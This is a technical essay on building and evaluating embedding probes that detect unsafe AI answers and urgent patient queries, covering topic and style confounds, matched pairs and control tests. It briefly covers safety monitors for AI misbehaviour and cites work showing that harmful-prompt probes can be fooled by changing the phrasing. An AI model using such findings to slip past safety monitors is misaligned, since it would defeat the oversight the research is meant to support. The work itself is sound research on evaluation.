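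The table gives the lowest and highest results across the four encoders. The top five rows are AUROCs, and the last two are the share of safe answers that a probe accepts when its threshold should let through only 5% of unsafe ones.

| | BeaverTails | PKU-SafeRLHF | Aegis 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe prototype | 0.509–0.545 | 0.457–0.501 | 0.358–0.405 |
| Answer length alone | 0.529 | 0.595 | 0.554 |
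| Twelve style features | 0.561 | 0.640 | 0.615 |
| Difference in means | 0.588–0.622 | 0.668–0.738 | 0.754–0.793 |
| Logistic regression | 0.632–0.695 | 0.733–0.843 | 0.818–0.857 |
| Safe answers accepted, prototype | 3.7–8.2% | 3.9–6.1% | 0.4–4.5% |
| Safe answers accepted, difference in means | 6.7–9.5% | 15.3–26.3% | 18.9–29.1% |

The prototype performs close to chance on the human-labelled corpora. On Aegis it is reliably worse than chance, because unsafe answers usually score as more similar to the safe mean than safe answers do. Kadadekar tested twelve combinations of corpus and encoder and, after correcting for multiple tests, found the prototype significantly above chance in one and significantly below it in six. The difference in means was above chance in all twelve, so the embeddings contained the information needed to separate the classes.

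Reversing the sign of the prototype's score would raise its AUROC on Aegis only to between 0.595 and 0.642, still well below that of the difference in means, and would lower it on BeaverTails. Choosing the sign also requires examples labeled unsafe, which the prototype was meant to avoid.

The geometry matches the formula. The cosine between the safe and unsafe means ranged from 0.825 to 0.999. For the Qwen vectors it was never below 0.997, partly because language-model vectors tend to point in a similar direction whatever the text. The gap $\Delta_+$ was tiny, between −0.035 and +0.004. Its sign matched whether the AUROC was above or below 0.5 in ten of the twelve combinations, and in the two exceptions the gap was almost exactly zero. On Aegis the gap was negative for every encoder, which by the formula means that the unsafe answers were more alike than the safe ones.

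The length and style baselines score text on features that have nothing to do with safety as such. The length baseline uses labels only to decide whether longer counts as safer. The style baseline is a logistic regression on twelve surface features, including punctuation, capital letters and list formatting. Length alone beat the prototype for every encoder on PKU-SafeRLHF and Aegis, and style beat it in every comparison. The difference in means always beat both baselines, but on BeaverTails its lowest AUROC was only 0.027 above the style baseline's. A direction fitted on answers can contain style as well as safety, even if it has a higher AUROC than the style baseline. Refusals were a smaller concern, since removing answers that open with a stock refusal changed the AUROC of the prototype and the difference in means by at most 0.015.

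Untuned logistic regression did better than the difference in means in all twelve combinations, by 0.044 to 0.105. Kadadekar had between about 4,000 and 16,000 training answers, far more than anyone is likely to have for a rare risk in user messages, and with that much data the correction for noisy directions should help. Scaling each class mean to length 1 before subtracting, which the audit also tried, changed little on the human-labelled corpora and lowered performance by up to 0.033 on Aegis.

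Both methods accepted few safe answers at this threshold. A score unrelated to safety would accept 5% of them, and the prototype accepted about that many or fewer. The difference in means accepted up to 29% on Aegis but less than 10% on BeaverTails. Kadadekar concludes that these scores are diagnostics and not filters.

### Scoring the prompt and ignoring the answer

To test how much of a good score comes from the answer, Kadadekar embedded only the prompt, kept the answer's label, and scored each prompt by its similarity to the safe mean minus its similarity to the unsafe mean. On the full corpora, this prompt-only score reached AUROCs of 0.679–0.731 on BeaverTails and 0.741–0.831 on PKU-SafeRLHF. Some prompts draw unsafe answers much more often than others, so the prompt embedding is a good predictor of the label. For every encoder, the prompt-only AUROC was higher than the AUROC of the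 difference in means on matched answers, where the embedding included the answer.

Matching the prompts removes the advantage. In PKU-SafeRLHF, the safe and unsafe answers in a pair share a prompt and therefore a prompt-only score, so the two classes have identical lists of scores and the AUROC is exactly 0.5. In BeaverTails, the AUROC fell only to 0.522–0.548, because a prompt can have unequal numbers of safe and unsafe answers, such as three safe and one unsafe. The Aegis answers are not matched, and the prompt-only score reached an AUROC of 0.621–0.649, so the prompts may account for some of the difference in means' strong result on that dataset.

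Topic is the equivalent problem for a probe on user text, which has no separate prompt to remove. An evaluation that doesn't control for topic can overstate the probe's performance in the same way.

### Replacing unsafe labels with unlabelled texts

The reference does not have to consist of labelled unsafe texts. Suppose an operator has labelled safe texts and a pile of unlabelled ones, of which a share $\pi_u$ is unsafe and the rest, $\pi_s$, safe. The mean of the pile is $\mu_m = \pi_s\mu_s + \pi_u\mu_u$. Subtracting it from the safe mean gives

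$$\mu_s - \mu_m = \pi_u(\mu_s - \mu_u),$$

because $\pi_s$ and $\pi_u$ add up to 1. This is the difference in means again, pointing the same way but shorter. With unlimited data the length would not matter. In a real sample, the safe texts that the operator labelled and the safe texts in the pile have slightly different means, and that discrepancy goes into the direction at full size however few unsafe texts there are.

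Kadadekar computed the safe mean from training answers and took the unlabelled pool from the validation answers, which came from different prompts. The AUROCs below again cover the four encoders. The last column shows results with a small set of labelled unsafe answers in place of the pool: 105 for BeaverTails, 634 for PKU-SafeRLHF and 80 for Aegis.

| | Full unlabelled pool | Share unsafe in full pool | Pool cut to 5% unsafe | Small labelled unsafe set |
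|---|---|---|---|---|
| BeaverTails | 0.581–0.609 | 57% | 0.481–0.530 | 0.571–0.612 |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | 0.623–0.668 | 51% | 0.483–0.533 | 0.625–0.693 |
| Aegis 2.0 | 0.563–0.710 | 29% | 0.460–0.563 | 0.720–0.791 |

The unlabelled reference gave most of the benefit of full labels when about half the pool was unsafe, but at 5% it was little better than guessing. Unsafe texts making up 5% of a pool shift its mean by only 0.05 times the distance between the safe and unsafe means, while the two safe means were 0.64 to 1.40 times that distance apart. Part of the gap between the safe means arose because the training answers were matched by prompt and the pool was not, so an operator who draws both sets from the same traffic could do somewhat better. On Aegis, 80 labelled unsafe answers worked better than more than 2,000 unlabelled ones for every encoder.

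Many risks occur in less than five per cent of user text. In the Czech cancer centre's logs of 79,658 search queries, Řeháček and colleagues found 28 medical emergencies and 2 statements of suicidal intent. The difference between the mean of such a log and the mean of known harmless queries would be almost entirely noise.

The same algebra gives a much better result when the operator starts from the rare class. If $\mu_u$ is the mean of a set of known emergencies, then $\mu_u - \mu_m = \pi_s(\mu_u - \mu_s)$, so when 95% of the unlabelled traffic is harmless, the direction keeps 95% of its length. Unlabelled traffic is therefore a poor reference for a safe mean but, in principle, a good one for an unsafe mean. Kadadekar did not test this arrangement. If the emergencies are synthetic and the traffic is real, the direction will also contain the difference between synthetic and real writing.

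### Detectors that model the spread

The audit covers cosine similarity to a single mean. It does not cover one-class methods, which also learn from safe texts alone but estimate how those texts are spread. *Local Sparsity Enables Unsupervised LLM Safety Detection* (2026) describes several. The Mahalanobis distance,

$$\sqrt{(z-\mu)^\top\Sigma^{-1}(z-\mu)},$$

measures how far a text is from the safe mean relative to the usual variation in each direction. A one-class support vector machine draws a boundary around the bulk of the safe texts, and other methods use several centres instead of one. *Trust The Typical* (2026) applies this approach to harmful prompts as well as to harmful outputs. Prototype methods that keep a mean for each class, such as the prompt filter that Chrabąszcz, Szatkowski and colleagues (2025) describe in *Efficient LLM Moderation with Multi-Layer Latent Prototypes*,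 already have a reference.

Modelling the spread helps when the risky texts lie outside the cloud of safe texts. In *Text-ADBench*, Xiao and Fan (2025) fitted ten detectors on one class of text at a time, using 33 frozen embeddings. When the outliers were encyclopedia entries of a different category, the average AUROC was often above 0.9. When the normal texts were positive IMDB film reviews and the outliers were negative ones, the average AUROC stayed between 0.44 and 0.56 for every embedding. On a second set of reviews, each a single sentence, the best embedding averaged 0.72. Positive and negative reviews share a topic, as do routine and urgent questions about diarrhea.

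*TAD-Bench* (Cao, Yang and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar split in messages written by people. Many of its detectors found email spam with AUROCs above 0.9 but rarely passed 0.6 on hate speech and offensive language. Its set-up differs in that it fitted the detectors on all the messages, including the roughly 3% that were anomalous.

One-class detectors can also flag harmless inputs because they are unfamiliar, as the prototype did with the calm question about a third topic. *Rethinking Jailbreak Detection of Large Vision Language Models with Representational Contrastive Scoring* (2025) tested a detector fitted only on harmless inputs to models that read images and text. Its precision dropped sharply once the researchers added harmless inputs from new domains, including questions about medical images.

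Such detectors may be more useful as a supplement to a classifier. Feng, Srivastava and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking and Improving Monitors for Out-Of-Distribution Alignment Failure in LLMs*, combined a safety classifier with the Mahalanobis distance, computed on a language model's activations, and a measure of how improbable the text is to a language model. On kinds of AI misbehaviour missing from the classifier's training data, recall rose from 39% to 45%.

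### What the reference puts into the direction

A reference fixes the sign, but it also affects what the direction measures, because the difference includes everything that differs between the two sets of texts. Řeháček and colleagues had this problem with a third attribute, topic sensitivity, which gives the top grade to questions about subjects like prognosis, fertility or the end of life. For 82% of the top-grade queries, they had no lower-grade counterpart on the same topic, so they subtracted the mean of all grade-0 queries, which were administrative. The resulting probe mostly separated clinical questions from administrative ones, and was poor at telling "What does HER2-positive mean?" from "How do I tell my children about the diagnosis?" Its best quadratic-weighted kappa was 0.49, the lowest of the three attributes.

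## Matched pairs and the topic confound

Topic can spoil an urgency probe in the same way. Suppose an operator collects urgent texts only about treatment and calm texts only about logistics. In the four-message example, the direction becomes

$$w = (0.8,\ 0,\ 0.6) - (0,\ 1,\ 0) = (0.8,\ -1,\ 0.6), \qquad \lVert w\rVert = \sqrt{2} \approx 1.41.$$

The two topic coordinates now outweigh the urgency coordinate. The table compares the four messages' scores along this direction with their scores when each topic supplied one calm and one urgent text.

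| Message | Both topics in both classes | Urgent only from treatment, calm only from logistics |
|---|---|---|
| Calm, treatment | −0.16 | 0.57 |
| Urgent, treatment | 0.45 | 0.71 |
| Calm, logistics | −0.16 | −0.71 |
| Urgent, logistics | 0.45 | −0.31 |

The two class means have the same length, so the midpoint between their projections onto the probe direction is 0. The probe flags the calm treatment question and passes the urgent logistics message, which might come from someone who can't find the emergency entrance. The link between topic and label in the training texts is a topic confound.

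The operator could easily miss the topic confound, because a test set from the same two sources contains only urgent treatment texts and calm logistics texts, and on those the probe has an AUROC of 1. On all four combinations of urgency and topic, its AUROC is 0.75.

A partial link between topic and urgency also causes errors. In this example, the calm treatment question scores higher than the urgent logistics message once treatment makes up about 62% of the urgent texts and 38% of the calm ones. Taking urgent texts from an emergency line and calm ones from a website's search box could easily produce a larger imbalance.

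### What a matched pair cancels

The confound can be remedied by subtracting the calm text from the urgent text on the same topic. The treatment pair gives (0.8, 0, 0.6) − (1, 0, 0) = (−0.2, 0, 0.6), and the logistics pair gives (0, −0.2, 0.6). Their average is (−0.1, −0.1, 0.6), the same direction the balanced set gave. The pairs don't have to cover the topics evenly. With nine treatment pairs for every logistics pair, the average is (−0.18, −0.02, 0.6), and both urgent messages still outscore both calm ones.

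Pairing works only because it gives both classes the same mix of topics, so balancing the topics another way has the same benefit.

Kadadekar's audit of AI responses provides a rough check on frozen embeddings. He tested a variant of the probe that computes one safe-minus-unsafe difference for each prompt, scales it to length 1 and averages over prompts. On the paired answers of PKU-SafeRLHF, the variant and the plain difference in means had AUROCs within 0.005 of each other for all four encoders. On BeaverTails, where the mix of safe and unsafe answers varies by prompt, the variant's AUROC was 0.014 to 0.034 higher. Fitting the plain difference on all training answers, instead of only those from prompts with both safe and unsafe answers, changed its AUROC by up to 0.063. These effects are modest, but Kadadekar measured all of them on test sets already matched by prompt.

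A pair can also match on something other than topic. In *Abstention Direction in Large Language Models*, Itai, Hirako and Yamagiwa (2026) used difference in means on the activations of Qwen3-4B to compute directions that make the model decline to answer. For harmful requests, they computed one version from harmful instructions in one public dataset and harmless ones in another. They computed the other from 64 pairs that shared a template, such as "Write a tutorial on how to", completed once with picking a lock and once with drafting a weekly meal plan. When added to the model's activations, the template-matched directions had a larger effect on how often it declined than the separately sourced ones. The same held for ambiguous questions and questions about fictional things.

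This evidence is about steering a model, not detecting anything in a text. The test questions also came from the templates, which may have favoured the template-matched directions. The lock and the meal plan also differ in topic, and sharing a template cancels only the phrasing. Pairs matched on topic avoid this problem, but differences in phrasing may remain.

### What a matched pair leaves in

Any difference that recurs across pairs ends up in $w$. If the urgent version is usually the longer one, $w$ partly measures length, as in the Yoruba "sentiment" probe that tracked message length almost perfectly.

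Phrasing is a common confound when the two classes come from different sources. Llorente-Saguer noticed that the harmful prompts in AdvBench all end with a full stop, while the harmless instructions in Alpaca mostly don't. A classifier using only the last character would have separated the two almost perfectly, so he stripped the final punctuation before fitting. Many activation-probe studies use these two datasets.

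Most such cues are harder to remove. In *False Sense of Security*, Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025) fitted support vector machines on the activations of several language models to separate harmful from harmless user prompts. The probes were more than 98% accurate on held-out prompts from the same datasets, but a naive Bayes classifier that only counted words and short phrases reached 84% to 100%. The researchers then used GPT-4o to replace the harmful content of each prompt while keeping its structure, so that a question about making a bomb became one about making bread. The probes classified only 8% to 37% of these rewritten prompts as harmless. When GPT-4o paraphrased the same harmless content into a different form, the probes classified 83% to 100% as harmless.

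The probes had therefore relied heavily on how people phrase harmful instructions. They were also too sensitive to particular words, and flagged 40% to 80% of a set of harmless questions like "How to kill a Python process". *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (2026) reports a milder version of the problem for activation probes on harmful requests. Those probes clearly beat a word-based classifier on prompts designed to defeat keyword matching, but much of that advantage disappeared on an independent set of prompts, where they flagged 29% to 42% of the benign prompts that sounded harmful.

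The training data in *False Sense of Security* lacked matched partners like the bread question. With enough of them among the negatives, the phrasing would cancel out of the difference in means, leaving only the difference in content.

Researchers studying rare risks usually have to use a language model to write the positive examples, and the model's writing habits then become another difference between the classes. When McKenzie and colleagues first asked GPT-4o for high-stakes and low-stakes messages, the results relied on words that gave away the label. They had to generate situations first and then the messages. They also discarded examples that a bag-of-words classifier, which ignores word order, could label from words such as "minor" or "trivial".

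Removing giveaway words from machine-written text may not remove its style. In *Linear Probing Provides Robust and Efficient Detection of Machine-Generated Text*, Quaremba, Yan and colleagues (2026) used logistic regression on a language model's activations to separate machine-written from human-written text, and reached nearly peak performance with fewer than 100 examples. The directions they fitted on different domains, languages and text generators were closely aligned, and texts scored higher the more heavily a model had edited them. So if a model rewrote every urgent text in a set of pairs and people wrote the calm ones, the probe's direction will probably partly reflect machine-written style, whichever model did the rewriting.

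Embedders can also pick up such a style. Habibullah, Alshiekh and colleagues (2026), in *Recipe-Matching, Not Equivalence*, trained a small Qwen3 embedder to match maths problems with reworded versions, and tested it on a benchmark whose rewordings came from Google's Gemini. Training on rewordings by a Qwen model that followed the benchmark's own prompt beat training on computer-algebra edits by 45 percentage points. Training on Qwen rewordings written under two unrelated prompts recovered 30 and 22 of those points, while training on paraphrases made by translating the text into another language and back recovered fewer than 2. The embedder had picked up something that the Qwen and Gemini rewordings shared. These embedders were fine-tuned, not frozen, so the result shows only that embeddings can carry a general machine-written style shared by models from different vendors.

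### Building pairs from a cancer centre's search logs

The Czech oncology study by Řeháček and colleagues is the fullest test of matched pairs on user text. They started with 79,658 search queries from a cancer centre. The table gives an example of each grade of their three attributes.

| Grade | Medical urgency | Psychological urgency | Topic sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | "I have a cough." | "What are the side effects of radiotherapy?" | "Where do I go for screening?" |
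| 1 | "Diarrhea six times a day, two days after chemotherapy." | "I cry every day since the diagnosis and can't cope." | "What does HER2-positive mean?" |
| 2 | "My face is swollen can't breathe." | "I no longer want to live." | "How do I tell my children about the diagnosis?" |

Training directly on queries and grades would have risked confounding each attribute with topic because, as they point out, a cluster of queries about liver metastases and one about parking are trivially easy to tell apart on every attribute. So they first sorted the queries into 1,889 topics with BERTopic, a tool that clusters texts by their embeddings. A language model then discarded the irrelevant topics, leaving 861 for training and 134 for testing.

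The logs contained few real top-grade urgency queries, and the researchers kept these for the test set, so language models wrote every top-grade training example for the two urgency attributes. Given a real query and examples from the same topic, Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash rewrote the query at a higher grade while preserving its length and register. OpenAI's GPT-5.4-mini then graded each rewrite without knowing the intended grade. Its grade matched the intended one for 94% of the medical urgency rewrites and 90% of the psychological urgency rewrites, and the researchers discarded the rest.

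When a top-grade query had no grade-0 partner, the researchers subtracted the mean of the grade-0 queries in the same topic, or the mean of all grade-0 queries if the topic had none. The table gives the share of top-grade training queries handled each way.

| | Medical urgency | Psychological urgency | Topic sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top-grade queries in the fit | 427 | 395 | 553 |
| Own grade-0 partner | 79% | 54% | 0% |
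| Grade-0 mean of the same topic | 21% | 41% | 18% |
| Mean of all grade-0 queries | 0% | 5% | 82% |

The first fallback still cancels topic, on average. The second does not, and for topic sensitivity it was the usual case.

The researchers also assigned each topic to only one of the training, validation and test sets, so memorising which topics are urgent would not help a probe on new topics. The split is a weaker safeguard than the pairs, because topics in different sets can still resemble each other. Kadadekar's prompt-only scores predicted the safety of answers even for prompts that were not in the training data.

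Even with matched pairs, a machine wrote the text on one side of every subtraction for both urgency attributes, and patients wrote the text on the other. Řeháček and colleagues acknowledge that $w$ could therefore include differences in length, register or generation style. To guard against this, they used Gemini to write the training rewrites and GPT-5.4 to choose and write the test queries, so that a quirk of one model family could not help on the other's text. This protects against habits specific to Gemini, but not against the style that Quaremba and Habibullah found across generators. A simple fix would be to have Gemini paraphrase the calm queries too, without raising their grade, so that its style appeared on both sides of the subtraction.

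### The 200 graded queries

The test pool holds 400 queries, 290 real and 110 synthetic. GPT-5.4 picked real queries likely to involve some risk, and the researchers sampled from these to get enough of each grade. The pool therefore contains far more risk than ordinary traffic. The researchers added the synthetic queries to fill the top grades, replacing seemingly calm queries whose grade two language models disagreed about. The replaced queries were probably the calm ones most likely to confuse a probe, so the test may be a little easier than real traffic.

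Only 28 of the pool's 80 medical emergencies and 2 of its 60 statements of suicidal intent are real, and the rest are synthetic. Two oncologists independently graded 200 of the 400 queries (all 110 synthetic ones and 90 real ones), then resolved their disagreements together.

The main results use only the 90 real queries. The table shows quadratic-weighted kappa against the oncologists' settled grades, and the last column shows the agreement between the oncologists. The three language models received the grade definitions and twelve borderline examples. Two are open-weight models that a hospital could run itself, and the third, GPT-5.4, served as an upper reference.

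| | Probe | gpt-oss-safeguard-20b | gpt-oss-120b | GPT-5.4 | Oncologists |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medical urgency | 0.65 | 0.64 | 0.72 | 0.73 | 0.78 |
| Psychological urgency | 0.81 | 0.76 | 0.89 | 0.98 | 0.96 |
| Topic sensitivity | 0.58 (single direction: 0.49) | 0.83 | 0.67 | 0.84 | 0.82 |

A single dot product did about as well on the urgency attributes as a 20-billion-parameter model built for moderation. Reporting real queries separately also addresses much of the concern about style, because people wrote all 90, so a preference for machine-written text can't push the urgent ones above the calm ones. Length is still a possible confound. Queries that describe symptoms are probably longer than queries about parking, and the study, unlike Kadadekar's, has no baseline that scores length alone.

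The probes' figures are also somewhat inflated because the researchers tried thirteen combinations of embedder and instruction for each attribute and reported the best one, choosing it on the same 90 queries. They did not do this for the language models.

For psychological urgency, the real queries mostly test whether a probe can tell distress from its absence. They include at most two statements of suicidal intent, so the score of 0.81 is hardly evidence about suicidal patients. The synthetic queries don't make up for this very well because they were much easier for the language models, which scored 0.94 to 0.99 on them and 0.64 to 0.89 on the real ones. The medical-urgency probe scored about the same on synthetic queries (0.63) as on real ones (0.65).

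### Why "no significant difference" is not equivalence

To compare the probe with each open-weight model, the researchers resampled the queries 1,000 times and recalculated the difference in kappa each time. The probe's kappa was higher than gpt-oss-safeguard-20b's by 0.02 on medical urgency and 0.05 on psychological urgency, and lower than gpt-oss-120b's by 0.06 on medical urgency and 0.08 on psychological urgency. None of these differences was statistically significant, because all four 95% intervals included zero.

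An interval can include zero because the two systems are nearly equal, or because the sample is too small to tell them apart. With ten queries, almost any two systems would show no significant difference. Showing equivalence takes a different test. One chooses a margin, the largest difference that wouldn't matter in practice, and has to reject both the hypothesis that the probe is worse than the model by more than that margin and the hypothesis that it is better by more than that margin.

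With 89 queries, this procedure succeeded only for a margin of 0.18. That is wider than the gap between the medical-urgency probe and the oncologists (0.13), and few hospitals would call such a difference negligible. Řeháček and colleagues therefore describe the probes as competitive with the open-weight models rather than equivalent to them. Sampling error is inversely proportional to the square root of the sample size, so halving it would take about 360 real queries, all graded by clinicians.

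### The attribute that failed

The oncologists also found topic sensitivity hard to grade. They initially disagreed on 101 queries, 100 of them over whether an acute physical emergency makes a topic highly sensitive. They decided that it doesn't, and that grade 2 requires lasting emotional or existential weight. Their agreement rose to 0.82 only after they adopted this rule, so the researchers do not rank systems on this attribute.

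The coding rule doesn't fully explain the probe's failure. Replacing every query's sensitivity score with the average for its topic preserves 81% of the variance, compared with 12% for medical urgency and 22% for psychological urgency. Some of that gap may be an artefact, because topic averages explain more variance by chance when topics have few queries, and the sensitivity data had about three queries per topic against seven for the other two. But chance alone wouldn't produce 81%.

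A probe for this attribute has to respond to topic to some extent, because the attribute is a property of the subject matter. However, this probe mostly picked up the contrast with its administrative reference, which helps separate grade 0 from grade 1 but hardly helps separate grade 1 from grade 2.

Řeháček and colleagues then fitted a linear classifier to the same embeddings, which raised kappa from 0.49 to 0.58. A small neural network gave no further improvement. This conflicts with their statement elsewhere that neither model improved on the single direction. A gap of 0.09 on 89 queries could easily be noise, so both statements may be fair.

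The researchers attribute the result to their pair construction, not to the absence of a sensitivity direction. They think their topics were too coarse to provide partners that kept the subject and changed its sensitivity. Another explanation is that no single direction exists. The step from "Where do I go for screening?" to "What does HER2-positive mean?" brings in medicine, and the step from there to telling one's children brings in grief and family. Those two steps need not point the same way in an embedding. A linear classifier for three grades normally has a separate weight vector for each grade, so it could follow both steps. Under this explanation, it should have a modest advantage over one direction.

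But the fitted classifier may instead have had that advantage because it gave less weight to noisy coordinates, as logistic regression does, or because it learned from all three grades, whereas the single direction came from grades 0 and 2 only. The neural network did not improve the results further, which suggests that curvature is not the obstacle, but either the embeddings could lack the signal or the training labels could be poor. The labels are somewhat suspect because a language model assigned them, and the single-direction probe's kappa was 0.15 higher against the language model's grades than against the oncologists'.

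The study does not report a direction fitted on grade 2 minus grade 1 within clinical subjects, which would be the easiest way to decide between the two readings. The pairs might contrast a question about what a recurrence is with a question about whether one's own cancer will come back. If that direction separated grades 1 and 2 on new topics, the problem was the original reference. If it did not separate them even with good pairs, the case for a single direction would be much weaker.

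### What the controls can rule out

In the study's first control, the researchers shuffled the grades randomly across queries and refitted each probe. Macro-F1, which averages a combined measure of precision and recall over the three grades, fell to chance level, a drop of 0.32 for medical urgency, 0.49 for psychological urgency and 0.37 for topic sensitivity.

In *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, Hewitt and Liang (2019) worried that a flexible probe might memorise a task that the vectors themselves do not represent. They gave each word a random part of speech, the same one every time it occurred, so that a probe could solve the task only by memorising. A linear probe on a language model's word vectors was 97.2% accurate on real parts of speech and 71.2% on random ones. A small neural network reached 97.3% and 92.8%, so its high accuracy on the real task is much weaker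 evidence of what the vectors represent. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objects that such a task is trivial and unlike natural language, since the best model for it is a pure memoriser.

Memorisation is a minor concern for a difference-in-means probe tested on unseen topics. Shuffling the grades does show that nothing in the pipeline leaks the answers. But this control can't detect a topic confound, because shuffling grades across all queries breaks their link to topic as well as their link to urgency. The topic-sensitivity probe, which mostly measured topic, passed the control as comfortably as the other probes.

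A stricter control would shuffle labels only among texts on the same topic. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) uses a similar control for activation probes that predict a model's success. The confound there is position in the text, since success is more common at some positions than others. The control shuffles labels only among examples at the same position, which preserves each position's success rate. Probes trained on the real labels beat the control probes by an average of 0.284 AUROC in one model and 0.263 in another.

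The equivalent for urgency is to shuffle grades within each topic. In the confounded four-message example, every treatment text in the training set is urgent and every logistics text is calm, so shuffling within topics leaves every grade unchanged. The refitted probe is identical to the original and gets the same score, which reveals the confound. An ordinary shuffle would have dropped the score to chance without revealing the confound.

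The most informative control in the oncology study changes the text rather than the labels. The researchers took topic-matched pairs and compared two edits, one that changed only the grade and one that paraphrased the query but kept the grade. Changing the grade moved the medical-urgency score 3.7 times as far as paraphrasing did, and the psychological-urgency score 6.2 times as far. These scores moved in the right direction in 94% to 99% of cases. For topic sensitivity, the ratio was only 1.9, and the score moved in the right direction in 78% of cases.

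Topic can't explain the urgency results, since both edits preserve it. General sensitivity to rewording can't explain them either, although paraphrasing a medical query still moved its score about a quarter as far as changing its grade did. The test can't rule out an effect of something a language model does only when it makes a query more urgent, such as using the same few alarming phrases. The real queries are a partial check on this, because patients don't share the model's stock phrases.

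The cosine between the medical and psychological urgency directions was between 0.40 and 0.60, while topic sensitivity had cosines of 0.13 to 0.50 with the other two. Řeháček and colleagues expected some correlation, and seriously ill patients are often distressed. But a shared machine-written style would produce the same pattern, because both urgency directions subtract embeddings of patients' text from embeddings of Gemini's, while the topic-sensitivity direction uses only real queries. Subtracting paraphrased calm queries instead would show how much of the overlap comes from style.

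### Removing a confounder without pairs

When matched pairs are impossible, an operator can remove a known confounder from the embeddings. In *The Medium Is Not the Message*, Fan, Sachan and colleagues (2025) used a linear method to erase information about a document's source or language from its embedding. This improved similarity and clustering for every embedder and task they tested, without worsening results on unrelated benchmarks.

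The four-message example shows why this could work for a probe. The difference between the two calm texts, (1, −1, 0), is a pure topic direction. Taking out the part of the confounded $w$ that lies along it leaves

$$(0.8,\ -1,\ 0.6) - (0.9,\ -0.9,\ 0) = (-0.1,\ -0.1,\ 0.6),$$

which is exactly the direction from matched pairs. The operator needs calm texts on both topics for this, and calm texts are plentiful. A real log has hundreds of topics, however, and erasing that many directions may take some of the urgency signal with them. It would not rescue topic sensitivity, because there the erased information is the attribute itself.

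## When a single direction is enough

Suppose the pairs are good and no confound is left in the direction. Scoring a message with one dot product still assumes a particular picture of how the embedder represents the attribute. Write the embedding of a text on topic $t$ as

$$z = m_t + g\,u + e,$$

where $m_t$ is the average embedding of calm texts on that topic, $g$ is the text's grade, $u$ is a fixed vector and $e$ is everything else about the text, such as its wording and length. Subtracting a calm text from an urgent one on the same topic removes $m_t$, and averaging over many pairs removes $e$. What remains points along $u$, so a text's dot product with it should rise with $g$. This picture has five premises:

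1. The attribute shifts embeddings by the same $u$ in every topic.
2. The attribute is one thing, so all its kinds share that $u$.
3. Higher grades lie further along $u$, including grades that played no part in the fit.
4. Everything else averages out as noise.
5. Adding and subtracting vectors works well enough even though normalised embeddings lie on a sphere.

No real embedder will satisfy all five exactly, so what matters is how badly each one fails for a given attribute.

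### The same shift in every topic

Comparing the differences within individual pairs shows whether an attribute moves the embeddings in the same direction for every topic. In the four-message example, the two pair differences, (−0.2, 0, 0.6) and (0, −0.2, 0.6), have a cosine of 0.36/0.40 = 0.9, which would be 1 without normalisation. The same cosine can be computed for every two pairs from different topics, and its spread matters as well as its average. Two pairs from the same topic are not informative because their differences tend to be similar anyway.

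Even a small average cosine between the pair differences can be a real signal, because two random vectors with 768 coordinates typically have a cosine within about 0.04 of zero. *Relevance Supervision Can Teach Neural Retrievers to Prefer LLM-Generated Text* (2026) uses this baseline for search embedders, on the differences between machine-written and human-written texts with the same meaning. Real embeddings cluster in part of the space, so the paper treats the baseline as idealised and adds a sign-flip check, which reverses some of the differences to remove any shared direction while keeping their lengths. The differences did share a direction, so a machine-written style alone can give the pairs a common direction.

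Each urgent text also needs its own calm text, because subtracting a shared one inflates the cosines between the differences. For example, three unrelated texts might have the perpendicular embeddings (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1). Subtracting the third from each of the others gives (1, 0, −1) and (0, 1, −1), which have a cosine of 0.5. Subtracting one overall calm mean from many urgent texts has the same effect.

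Low cosines are harder to interpret, because they may mean that the shift differs between topics or only that each pair carries a lot of incidental wording. Averaging the differences within each group of topics and comparing the averages can distinguish the two cases. If every difference has length 1 and the shared part makes up a tenth of its squared length, individual differences have an average cosine of only 0.1, but the averages of two groups of 50 pairs have a cosine of about 0.85. If the groups shift at right angles, the cosine between their averages stays near 0 however many pairs are used. Said and colleagues made this comparison when they fitted directions on separate sets of topics, but they chose the layers where the mean differences agreed best, which biases the comparison in the method's favor.

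Braun tested whether the cosines predict how well steering works in Llama 2-7B-Chat. For each of the 36 behaviours, he added the mean-difference vector to the model's activations and measured how far its answers moved towards the behaviour. About a third of all samples moved the wrong way, and the share ranged from 3% to 50% across behaviours. Behaviours whose pair differences agreed more closely with their mean had larger steering effects and fewer reversals.

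This disagreement also makes the pair differences partly cancel when they are averaged. Braun divided the length of each pair difference by the length of the mean difference. This ratio averages 1 if all the differences are identical and grows as they cancel. It was about 2 for the behaviours that responded best and more than 4 for the worst. If the differences are equally long, a ratio of 2 means that they have an average cosine of about 0.5 with the mean and 0.25 with each other, so even in the best case a typical difference was some 60 degrees from the mean. For a ratio of 4, the cosines are about 0.25 and 0.06.

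These results concern steering a language model. For detection, the relevant measurement is Braun's $d'$, the gap between the classes relative to their spread along the mean-difference line. $d'$ correlated with both the agreement between pairs and steering success, so an operator who finds low cosines should also expect the two classes' scores to overlap.

High cosines are weaker evidence than low ones. Braun also built the pairs in seven ways, some with an explicit instruction in the prompt to show or avoid the behaviour. For most behaviours, ten pairs with an instruction and no answer filled in were enough to give a direction with a cosine above 0.95 to the one from the full data. But none of the seven ways gave clearly better steering than the others. The differences probably agreed so well partly because they all contained the instruction. Stock phrases in machine-written urgent messages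 could raise the cosines in the same way.

### Several kinds under one label

A label such as "harmful" may cover texts that have little in common. Suppose two equally common kinds of harm shift the mean embedding by (0.6, 0.2) and (−0.6, 0.2). These could be threats against others and despair about oneself, if their tones differ from neutral text in opposite directions. A probe fitted to either kind alone has a gap of $\sqrt{0.36+0.04} \approx 0.63$. The pooled difference in means is the average of the two shifts, (0, 0.2), so each kind has a gap of only 0.2 along the pooled direction, (0, 1).

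With a standard deviation of 0.2 in every direction, the separate probes each have an AUROC of 0.99 on their own kind, and the pooled probe has 0.76 on the mixture. No other single direction does better on the mixture, because tilting towards one kind loses more on the other than it gains. An operator who flags a message whenever either separate probe's score passes its midpoint catches about 94% of harmful messages and flags about 11% of harmless ones. At the same false-positive rate, the pooled probe catches 42% of harmful messages.

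The cost of pooling depends on the angle between the kinds. For two equally common kinds with shifts of equal length and cosine $c$, the pooled direction keeps a fraction

$$\sqrt{\frac{1+c}{2}}$$

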